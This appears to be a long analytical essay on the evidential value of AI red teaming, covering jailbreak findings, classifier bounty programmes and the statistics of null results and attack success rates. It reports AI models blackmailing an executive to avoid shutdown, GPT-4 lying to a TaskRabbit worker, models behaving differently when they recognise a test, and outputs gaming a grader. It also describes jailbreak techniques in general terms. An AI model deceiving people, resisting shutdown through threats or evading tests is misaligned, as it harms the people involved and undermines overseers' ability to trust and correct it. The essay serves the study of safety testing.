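| Microsoft's automated voice scam | Jailbreaks, persuasion techniques, speech software | A demonstration that a model could run the whole scam |
| Microsoft's video application | The type of flaw and its remedy | Its presence in this product |
| AISI's ten-minute jailbreak | The technique | That it worked on this system |
| AISI's seven-hour jailbreak | That such jailbreaks exist | The technique |
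| FAR.AI's 697 jailbreaks | The 60 or so techniques behind them | Which combinations worked, and on which model |

Premise 1 is true if "unknown" means unknown to the people responsible for the system, since almost all of these findings were new to them. It is much less certain if "unknown" means that nobody had thought of such a failure. Red teamers sometimes discover failures of that sort, as when OpenAI's testers heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice, but most of the examples here are new instances of familiar kinds of failure. This weakens one argument for red teaming, that only open-ended human attack can find the real dangers. Much of what FAR.AI found came from software recombining a list, and a purely random search with no human guidance produced 63 of the Grok jailbreaks and 18 of the Gemini ones.

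New instances of a known problem are still worth finding. The manager of the video application could not use the general knowledge that old versions of FFmpeg are dangerous until someone told him his product contained one.

### Are the findings valuable?

He also had the authority to replace it. Premise 2, that findings are valuable, depends on someone in his position receiving the finding and acting on it. The evidence that this happens is mixed.

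AISI attributes the better defences it has seen partly to companies' efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. But it also credits new forms of safety training and additional monitoring, so we can't tell from this how much red teaming contributed. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is a difference between two systems, not a change in one system after a repair.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who did red teaming or worked close to it in China. Most worked for technology companies or specialist contractors, and five were university researchers. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience. The interviewers recruited through social networks and then asked participants to suggest others. The interviews averaged 46 minutes, excluding two early ones used to refine the questions. Two members of the research team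 independently labelled each passage of the transcripts by theme and settled their disagreements by discussion.

Eleven participants described red teaming that started only after developers had built the software, and four said it came just before public release. Ren and colleagues say this treats red teaming as "the last pass". By then the company has spent its money and promised a release date. A fault in the wording of a filter is still easy to fix, but a fault in the basic design may require starting again, and managers may not want to hear about it.

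One participant said that he and his colleagues, while testing weather-forecasting software, found a way into the underlying system that let them pause the sensors supplying it with data. The leadership was amused at first and thought the team's fabricated disaster reports might make good promotional material. When the leaders understood the implications, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The participant said the engineers defending the system had no way to fix the flaw. Another participant said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. He described one government project on which six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers.

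These are individual recollections, and Ren and colleagues did not count how many findings went unrepaired. People with a grievance may also be readier to talk. The sample comes only from China, where red teaming has some distinctive features. One outside expert, for instance, tested a government chatbot against a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms drawn up by government agencies and companies that monitor public opinion. So we can't tell from the interviews whether most red-team findings are wasted, in China or elsewhere. They do show that a company can pay for a discovery and then refuse to use it.

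The interviews also include a counterexample. A participant who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said that its early results fell short of Apple's requirements for release in the App Store. This put the team under great pressure, and the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. But the company couldn't just tell the testers to stop, because the release was partly Apple's decision.

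The sensitive-terms list also matters for premise 1. A social-media company gave one participant and his three colleagues a set of keywords each, and even their discussions stayed within the list. Work like this can confirm that a chatbot avoids the listed terms, but it is poorly suited to finding a failure nobody anticipated. The expert with the government list, by contrast, had a manager who told him to use his imagination and skip strategies already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed those.

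DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused every time it was asked directly for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. But Struppek and colleagues then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2. Unchanged, it worked on every harmful request they tested, with about 15 minutes' effort. The jailbroken model also remained nearly as competent in biology, chemistry and coding as before, which partly addresses the concern that its compliant replies might be useless.

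Struppek and colleagues conclude that any changes DeepSeek made to the model's safeguards did not fix a publicly known weakness. Publishing the weakness had not protected this later model, and their test can't show why. DeepSeek's engineers may not have seen the jailbreak, may have seen it and done nothing, or may have tried a repair that didn't work.

It may also be too late to fully repair V4-Pro, because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running that version. A company that keeps its weights private can repair a weakness for every user at once. The V4-Pro finding is most useful to people other than DeepSeek's engineers, such as a business deciding whether to build on the model or an official deciding how to prepare for its misuse. It is also useful to attackers. FAR.AI says it reports patchable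 weaknesses to developers and shares the others with the wider community.

Premise 2 should therefore be that a finding is valuable if it reaches someone able and willing to act on it, since some findings never do. Someone making the discovery defence can accept this and blame the managers rather than the method. But to show that its red team benefited the public, a company has to say what happened to the failures the team found, not just how many there were.

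### Two contested demonstrations

The failures discussed so far have been easy to recognise. Any reader would agree, for example, that a model had produced nerve-agent instructions. Two well-known demonstrations are harder to recognise as failures because people disagree about what the testers saw.

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test early versions for the ability to acquire resources and copy themselves. In one exercise, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker solved the puzzle.

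OpenAI included the episode in its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), and many people retold it as a machine deciding to hire a person and deceive him. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later read ARC's fuller account and pointed out how much a researcher had helped the model, including by suggesting TaskRabbit and operating the website for it. The system card also reported that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at acquiring resources and copying themselves without help.

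The popular version of the story is wrong because the model had help, but the episode still supports a smaller claim. An early version of GPT-4 wrote a false statement about itself that served to get a task done, and nobody had dictated the lie. This disproves any claim that the model could not produce such a statement. The episode doesn't show that the model could have thought of hiring someone and carried out the plan alone. Since ARC tested early versions, the episode is also only indirect evidence about the GPT-4 that the public used.

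Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a more systematic test. The researchers gave a model control of an email account at an invented company. The messages it read showed that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon. The researchers then recorded whether the model threatened to expose him. They ran the scenario many times on models from several developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

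Anthropic made the demonstration easy to reproduce by publishing its code and using models that other people could obtain. The setting is a weakness, because the researchers placed the affair and the shutdown side by side in a small number of emails and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and said that it knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time. The 96 per cent is the share of runs of this scenario that ended in blackmail. It does not measure how often a model managing a real company's email would blackmail someone, which depends on how often anything resembling the scenario occurs.

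Some critics suspect that the models recognised the scenario as the plot of a thriller and acted accordingly. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This is evidence against the simplest form of the suspicion, that the model misbehaved because it thought the situation wasn't real. But it doesn't rule out the suspicion entirely, because what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

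Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, make the general objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on whether AI systems scheme against people with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe, on seeing a swan, signed "water" and "bird". Admirers thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she may have signed first for the water and then for the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that trainers had prompted many of the signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming similarly relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes models' behavior in words that presuppose human motives.

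A red teamer can reply that they claimed only that the failure was possible. One genuine example is enough to show that a model can produce a blackmail threat when nobody has told it to. More examples, or a control group, would help to estimate how often this happens or explain why, but the tester never offered to do either. Doctors similarly publish reports of single patients to alert colleagues that a drug can have a certain effect.

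A single transcript can prove that a model behaved in a certain way, but not why. Anyone can read the message that Claude Opus 4 wrote and see that it is a threat, just as anyone can recognise the lie to the TaskRabbit worker. The threat does not establish that the model schemed to save itself. The same words could have come from a model that pursues its own survival, one that continues a familiar kind of story, or one that follows cues the researchers left without noticing, as the trainers of the chimpanzee Nim did. Summerfield and colleagues are right that anecdotes cannot show which explanation is correct.

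Comparisons can narrow down the possible explanations for a failure. Anthropic varied its scenario, for instance by changing whether the model faced replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. If the threats stop when the model no longer faces shutdown, then the prospect of shutdown had something to do with them, although a model that is continuing a story might respond to the same change. In the CAPTCHA exercise, ARC could have run the task again without suggesting TaskRabbit. If the model had then failed to find a worker, it would still have lied in the original run, but readers would have learned much sooner how little else it had done.

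## What a search that finds nothing establishes

Suppose a red team attacks the chatbot for months and never gets it to give chemical-weapons instructions. A common view is that this proves nothing, and people who hold it often quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that programmers can use tests to reveal bugs, "but never to show their absence".

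### Dijkstra's argument and its exceptions

The remark follows from an argument about hardware. Dijkstra's university had a computer whose circuits could multiply any two 27-digit binary numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, about 18 million billion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. An engineer can check only a tiny sample, which may leave out whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly show that the multiplier is correct while treating it as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. He wanted programmers to structure their programs clearly, so that people could show by reasoning that the programs were correct. Engineers cannot yet show this for a language model, because they train it instead of writing out its steps.

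Taken literally, the remark is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the quotation, describes two exceptions. If a program accepts only a limited set of inputs, a tester can try them all. Even if the inputs are endless, a test rules out bugs for the inputs it covered. Neither exception helps much with a chatbot, because it accepts too many inputs for a tester to try them all and may answer a prompt it refused in an earlier test.

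A more useful exception is that a random sample of multiplications can show that mistakes are rare, though it cannot show that the multiplier never makes one. Dijkstra was not satisfied with that, because nobody knows in advance which few multiplications the machine will have to perform, and every one of them has to be right. For many chatbot failures, evidence of a low rate is still useful. A company might accept that one parent in a million gets a bad answer about cleaning products. But someone who wants to make a nerve agent looks for prompts that work instead of sending a random sample, so evidence that failures are rare is much less reassuring about him than about the parents.

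### The rule of three

Suppose a tester sends the chatbot *n* prompts, and each has the same unknown probability *p* of producing a harmful reply, whatever happened with the others. The chance that all *n* replies are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high *p*. To turn this into a number, find the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

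*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur, who argues that a clean result can support limited claims about safety, credits it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

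AdvBench, a widely cited public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent, or about one failure in 174 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, and a model that passed every one would have a bound of one in 701. The 95 per cent describes the method. A model that fails more often than one time in 174 would refuse all 520 prompts less than 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the model tested is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test.

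Whether 0.57 per cent is reassuring depends on the harm and on how many people use the system. If customers sent the chatbot a million requests of the same kind, the bound would allow up to about 5,700 harmful replies.

The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent, but test sets often break this assumption because many of their prompts come from a few templates. A chatbot that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. The standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between replies within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 2 per cent. Kaur warns that using the corrected number in the formula is only an approximation, but any positive correlation makes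 a run with no failures more likely.

Published results often leave out figures that readers need to estimate failure rates. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a bad response to four of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates from this that the failure rate per prompt was probably between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many of those were bad. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate that matters to customers because they receive one response to each prompt.

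Kaur also made a preliminary review of nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. She found only one result that included the exact numbers of failures and trials, and none that included the information needed to judge how much the trials depended on each other. The newest document dates from May 2025, so we can't tell from the review whether developers' reporting has improved since.

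### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur judges how strong a clean result is as evidence by comparing how likely it would be under two hypotheses. Suppose the chatbot gives harmful replies either to one test prompt in 1,000, which the company considers too many, or to one in 2,000, which it considers acceptable. She usually sets the second rate at half the first because that is the improvement safety reports most often claim.

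The worse chatbot would get through 520 prompts without a failure 59.4 per cent of the time, and the better one 77.1 per cent of the time. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

*[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77*

Multiplying the odds that we have the worse chatbot by this ratio gives the odds after the test. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should lower the chance of the worse one from 50 per cent to 44, a very small change for a test of 520 prompts.

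Kaur calls the 59.4 per cent figure the false-certification probability. It is the chance that a system with this failure rate would pass, not the chance that a system that has passed is unsafe. The company would need 2,995 prompts to bring this probability below 5 per cent.

The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common failures. If the rates in question are one in 100 and one in 200, a clean run has a 0.5 per cent chance under the worse hypothesis and a 7.4 per cent chance under the better one. The likelihood ratio is about 0.07, and someone who started at 50 per cent should drop to about 7. Kaur calculates the number of independent prompts needed for claims of different strength:

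| What a clean result would support | Failure rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Odds of the worse hypothesis halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5 per cent | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
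| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A suite of 2,100 prompts is large enough to support every claim in the one-in-100 column. At a rate of one in 1,000, it supports only the upper bound and the halving, and at rarer rates it supports only the upper bound.

The strength of the claim the company needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, she should ask for evidence that lowers those odds a hundredfold. If she starts with higher odds that it is unsafe, she should ask for stronger evidence.

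Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as an example of the most a developer could run. A clean result from that many prompts cannot even halve the odds of a failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. She does not claim that chemical or biological misuse falls below that rate, since hardly anyone has measured how often such failures occur. If it does, a larger set of prompts will not help, and the developer will need another kind of evidence. A stricter judge could help, because counting borderline replies as failures gives the test more failures to find.

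Kaur then compares the evidence from a clean run with the evidence from a run that contains one failure. She measures both in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. With 520 prompts and possible failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, a single failure gives 0.63 bits in favour of the higher rate, and a clean run gives 0.38 bits in favour of the lower one. The gap grows as failures become rarer. If the higher rate is one in 100,000 and the lower is still half that, a single failure gives 266 times as much evidence as a clean run. The two give equal evidence when the higher rate is about 0.69/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts, that is one in 750. Above that rate, a clean run gives more evidence than a single failure.

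This is Kaur's most surprising result, but her main example is less striking than it sounds. She finds that when the worse chatbot fails on one prompt in 100, a clean run is worth 1.4 times as much as a single failure. But over 520 prompts that chatbot would fail about five times on average, and the better one between two and three times. A single failure is therefore also evidence for the better chatbot, though weaker evidence than a clean run. A clean run outweighs a failure that counts against the system only when the worse chatbot's failure rate is between about one in 750 and one in 375. Kaur notes in the paper, but not in its abstract, that the failure rate determines whether a single failure counts for or against the system.

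### Whether a system can be made to fail at all

The calculations so far concern how often a system fails. A buyer of the chatbot might instead ask whether anyone, by any method, could get it to explain how to make a nerve agent. One reproduced failure is very strong evidence that someone could. If the tester's procedure wrongly reports a failure 5 per cent of the time, a reported failure multiplies the odds that the system can fail by 20.

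A clean run on a fixed set of prompts barely changes those odds. If only one in billions of possible prompts works as a jailbreak, a set of 520 will almost certainly miss it, so a clean run is almost as likely if the jailbreak exists as if it doesn't. Kaur warns against comparing this likelihood ratio with the one for failure rates, because the two concern different questions. Comparing them can make a failure look eighteen times as informative as a clean run.

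Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence is close to true of red teaming, at least when the prompts are written in advance. A skilled tester who adapts as she goes may provide much better evidence of absence.

### When people do the attacking

When each prompt depends on the reply to the last, the unit to count is the campaign, meaning the complete adaptive attempt. An expert who sends 100 such prompts has therefore run one trial. Treating the prompts as 100 independent trials would give an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the failure rate, but the exact formula for a single trial gives 95 per cent, which rules out very little. A second independent campaign has to start again, with a different tester or a fresh random start and nothing carried over. If ten testers swap tips as they go, the company has fewer than ten independent trials.

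With so few trials, the testers' failure is informative only if they would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system and failed against a safe one. Suppose that a skilled tester breaks unsafe chatbots in 90 per cent of campaigns and acceptably safe ones, which need not be unbreakable, in 10 per cent. Her campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe chatbot as against an unsafe one, so a failure cuts the odds that the chatbot is unsafe by a factor of nine, or 3.17 bits. To get as much evidence from a fixed set of prompts that the chatbot's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000, the company would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures.

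If a tester breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often, her failure to break a system is no evidence about whether it is safe. This applies both to a tester who breaks 90 per cent of all systems, whose failure was bad luck, and to a hurried crowdworker who breaks almost none and would have failed anyway. Even if a tester breaks 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 85 per cent of safe ones, five failed campaigns together provide only 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one by the more discriminating tester. All these rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real red teams.

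A ninefold change in the odds can still leave a lot of doubt. By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so someone might reasonably start out 90 per cent confident that a new system has one. The skilled tester's failed campaign should lower that confidence to 50 per cent.

To learn how often its testers would succeed against an unsafe system, a company needs a positive control, a system known to have the failure. Medical laboratories similarly run tests on samples they know are infected. The chatbot's developer could leave a weakness in one version, give the testers both versions without saying which is which, and count how many campaigns find the weakness. If nine in ten do, the same testers' failure against the release version is evidence that it has no similar weakness. The planted weakness has to be about as hard to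 find as the ones the company worries about. A model with no safeguards would be a poor control for testing filters, since almost anyone could break it.

Kaur writes that developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their testers succeed against these models. The testers' success rate against an acceptably safe system is harder to estimate because someone first has to establish that a system is safe. She suggests setting an upper limit on this rate, which gives a cautious estimate of how strongly a null result supports the claim that the tested system is safe.

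A positive control can also mislead if the model being tested behaves differently when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Testers might find the failure in the control every time but miss it in a model that hides it. This is probably a bigger problem for tests of what a model can do, or will do unprompted, than for jailbreaks, where the tester can type exactly what a customer would.

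### From the test to real use

Suppose a company's chatbot gives dangerous answers to every request in one language, and the test set contains no prompts in that language. The chatbot will pass the test no matter how many of those prompts the testers send, but if most customers write in that language, most will get dangerous answers. An upper bound on the failure rate for test inputs therefore does not limit the failure rate in use. To apply the bound to real use, the company needs a linking assumption, a reason to believe that the test resembles real use in the ways that affect failure.

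Kaur checked how closely the prompts in two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 opening messages from real chatbot conversations. On one measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real messages. A second measure gave almost the same result. But most chatbot users are not attackers, and the designers were trying to imitate those who are. Kaur acknowledges that the prompts could differ from ordinary messages and still be close to real attacks. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and she knows of none.

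When human testers find nothing, the company can infer that the attackers it fears would also fail only if it assumes that those attackers are no more skilled, patient or motivated than the testers and will face the same version of the system. If a system withstands a weekend of attacks by amateurs, the company has learned little about whether it would withstand a trained chemist with three months to work.

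Kaur's paper warrants some caution. It is a July 2026 preprint by a single author at a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs. She describes the mathematics as elementary and claims no novelty for it, so the arithmetic is easy to check. The failure rates are less certain, because published estimates for leading models are sparse and she had to assume them. She expects her broad conclusions about rates of one in 100 and one in 10,000 to hold across the plausible range, but not the exact percentages. The results also depend on which hypotheses are compared. If the worse chatbot were compared with one that never failed, instead of one that failed half as often, lowering the odds by a given factor would take about half as many prompts.

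Kaur considers it an open question whether adaptive attackers can find rare failures much more efficiently than random sampling does. If they can, a failed search by good attackers could support claims that could not be supported by testing any feasible number of randomly sampled prompts.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested one kind of safeguard this way several times, and attackers kept searching after the first search that found nothing. Its Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and cut off a reply when they detect forbidden content. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

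For the first exercise, which lasted two months, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

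The widely quoted figure of more than 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate. *Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total at 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic divided its logs into blocks of time and counted every block in which a participant sent a query. It chose the block length to match the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey, and acknowledges that the participants may have overstated their hours.

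Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which here meant one that drew answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But nine reports contained answers to more than six of the questions at that level of detail. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's reason was that an amateur would need reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon. It also found that many of the high-scoring answers were padded or vague and had gamed the automated grader. That is a reasonable defence of the goal, but the null result still covers only universal jailbreaks.

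One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not count it, after tracing it to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) once the classifier had flagged a reply. That was fair as a judgment of the classifier, which had flagged the reply, but the report still showed that the system as a whole could let through content it was meant to block. Anthropic concluded that red teams should test the surrounding software as well.

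The company also could not sell the prototype, because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Engineers then built improved classifiers that refused far less. The paper reports good results for them on automated tests, but cautions that results from tests that reused the participants' earlier attacks may not be fully representative, because nobody had been attacking the new version.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a classifier-guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to its web page on *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. On 9 February, as The Decoder reported, Anthropic's Jan Leike posted that someone had done so, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Four days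 later, Anthropic announced that four people had got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one.

The public demonstration doesn't show that the prototype result was wrong, because participants attacked a different version with different questions. Anthropic does not specify how the classifiers in the demonstration differed from the prototype. It does note two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automated grader gave participants immediate feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared.

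Still, the demonstration helps show how much the earlier null result established. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to break and one participant in 339 could do it. A group of 183 would then find nothing 58 per cent of the time. If the chance depended on hours instead, at one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, then 4,720 hours of testing would produce none 28 per cent of the time. These are rough calculations from a single success, and the two counts of participants are not quite comparable, since 339 is also the number of people who passed the first question. But the rule of three leads to the same conclusion, that the first exercise was too small to rule out a system that one attacker in a few hundred could break. With no successes among 183 participants, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1.6 per cent, and the rate in the demonstration was 0.3 per cent.

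*Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up paper from January 2026, provides something close to a positive control. Anthropic ran similar bounty programmes against four later systems, each with eight questions and a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000. It counted jailbreaks that worked on more than five questions as high-risk. The last column below counts those that worked on all eight.

| System | Model it guarded | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Worked on all eight |
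|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier backed by a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| A monitor inside the model, backed by a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The testers found universal jailbreaks in the first two systems, so we know that this kind of programme can find them. The null result for the newest system, after an estimated 1,736 hours, is therefore more informative than the one for the prototype, but it is still not strong evidence. At the rate at which testers broke the oldest of the four systems, 198,000 queries would produce about one universal jailbreak on average, and none about a third of the time. The drop in high-risk jailbreaks is slightly better evidence. At the oldest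 system's rate, we would expect three or four, and the chance of finding no more than one would be about 12 per cent. Both calculations treat queries as independent, which they are not. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards during the testing.

Bounty hunters also found no universal jailbreak in the system that backs a low-compute classifier with a stronger one, despite sending it 569,000 queries, nearly three times as many as they sent to the newest system. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks in that system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

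## What attack success rates establish

Anthropic's bounty hunters found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in the oldest of those four systems and one in the newest, but they also sent the oldest more than three times as many queries. The jailbreak counts alone therefore don't show that the newest is safer. A company that claims version B is safer than version A has to measure the safety of both.

### How red teaming came to produce numbers

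An expert who writes up a handful of failures by hand has little use for a success rate, but automation changed this. In DeepMind's test of Gopher, which the Frontier Model Forum describes, one language model wrote about 500,000 questions, Gopher answered them, and a scoring model picked out the offensive answers. Once software has scored every reply, calculating a success rate takes almost no extra work.

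Developers also wanted to compare models. In the same 2023 paper, Anthropic called red teaming "more art than science" and hoped to standardise it, partly to establish a shared baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues find that people now routinely use attack success rates to argue that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a fix worked, or that one jailbreak is better than others.

### What a rate estimates

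Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the difficulty. Suppose 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40 per cent on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Anyone who calls the new treatment better is also making a claim about future patients and assuming that three-year survival matters more than side effects or cost. No competent researcher would compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak studies often make such comparisons.

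An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of an underlying probability, which they write as α. Its value depends on three choices:

- the attack goals, meaning the range of harmful requests that the test is supposed to represent
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access, the number of tries and the system's settings
- the definition of success, meaning what an ideal expert would count as a harmful reply

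Comparing two attack success rates supports a claim about safety only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the tests measure them accurately. A company could accurately measure a probability that has nothing to do with safety, for example by defining a failure as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and counting such replies without error.

### One try or 392

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang et al., 2023) compares two attacks on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. The older attack, GCG, adds a string of odd characters to a request and refines that string over 500 steps. The new attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 31 per cent for GCG and 89 per cent for their method.

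The two figures answer different questions. For GCG, the researchers generated one reply to the final version of each request. For their own attack, they generated eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and had a scoring program pick the most promising one. If a request has probability *p* of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is:

*1 − (1 − p)ᴷ*

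If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success (*p*), the chance that at least one of 392 attempts (*K*) succeeds is 98 per cent. A high success rate over many attempts can therefore come from an attack that almost always fails on a single try.

Both ways of counting are valid. A parent who asks the chatbot about cleaning products reads one reply, so the single-try rate is relevant. Someone trying to make a nerve agent can ask again, so the chance of at least one success may matter more, provided they can recognise a correct answer and the company doesn't block their account first. But a single-try rate can't be compared with a rate that allows repeated tries.

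Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, this time drawing 49 replies per request under every setting. The single-try rate stayed near 20 per cent under most settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose as the settings made the model's choices more random. To see how this can happen, suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The single-try rate is 20 per cent, and so is the share that succeed at least once in 49 tries. If all 100 requests instead succeed one time in five, the single-try rate is still 20 per cent, but after 49 tries nearly every request has succeeded at least once.

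Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than plain repetition. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues (2024), put them unaltered to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and drew 50 replies to each at a very random setting. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply was judged a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had reached 88 per cent on the same model, and many of the others were below 60 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the 83 and 88 per cent are not directly comparable, because the two teams used different judges. Llama 2 is also an old model, so the result is a warning about method, not evidence about current systems. The result also does not mean that the model gave dangerous help with 83 per cent of the requests, since the 160 include the harmless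 question about dating apps.

Attack success rates with the same name can also measure different things. Suppose a tester has ten jailbreaks, and each works on a different tenth of the forbidden chemistry questions. She can report 100 per cent, because at least one jailbreak works on each question, or 10 per cent, because that is the most any single jailbreak achieves. Published papers have used the label "Top-1" for both kinds of figure.

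Attack success rates also depend on which system the attacks were developed against. If testers tune their attacks on version A of the chatbot and replay them against version B, B may look safer only because the attacks were not tuned to it.

Comparisons of success rates between subjects can also mislead if the requests in one are more demanding than those in another. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80 per cent for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest of any category. But several of the ten requests asked only whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as write campaign materials. In the sample replies from another model, Llama 3 refused the one request whose fulfilment would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. Nobody had checked that the requests in different categories were equally demanding. Chouldechova and colleagues compare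 this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

### When the judge errs

Even if the goals and conditions match exactly, the judge can make equally safe systems look different. Let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of harmful replies that the judge correctly counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) the share of harmless replies that it counts by mistake. With one try per request, the rate that testers should expect to report is:

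*expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)*

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail on half of all attempts and the judge is right about 80 per cent of each system's replies. The judge makes different mistakes on the two systems, however. For 100 replies from each, their figures imply the following:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 50 | 50 |
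| Harmful replies the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
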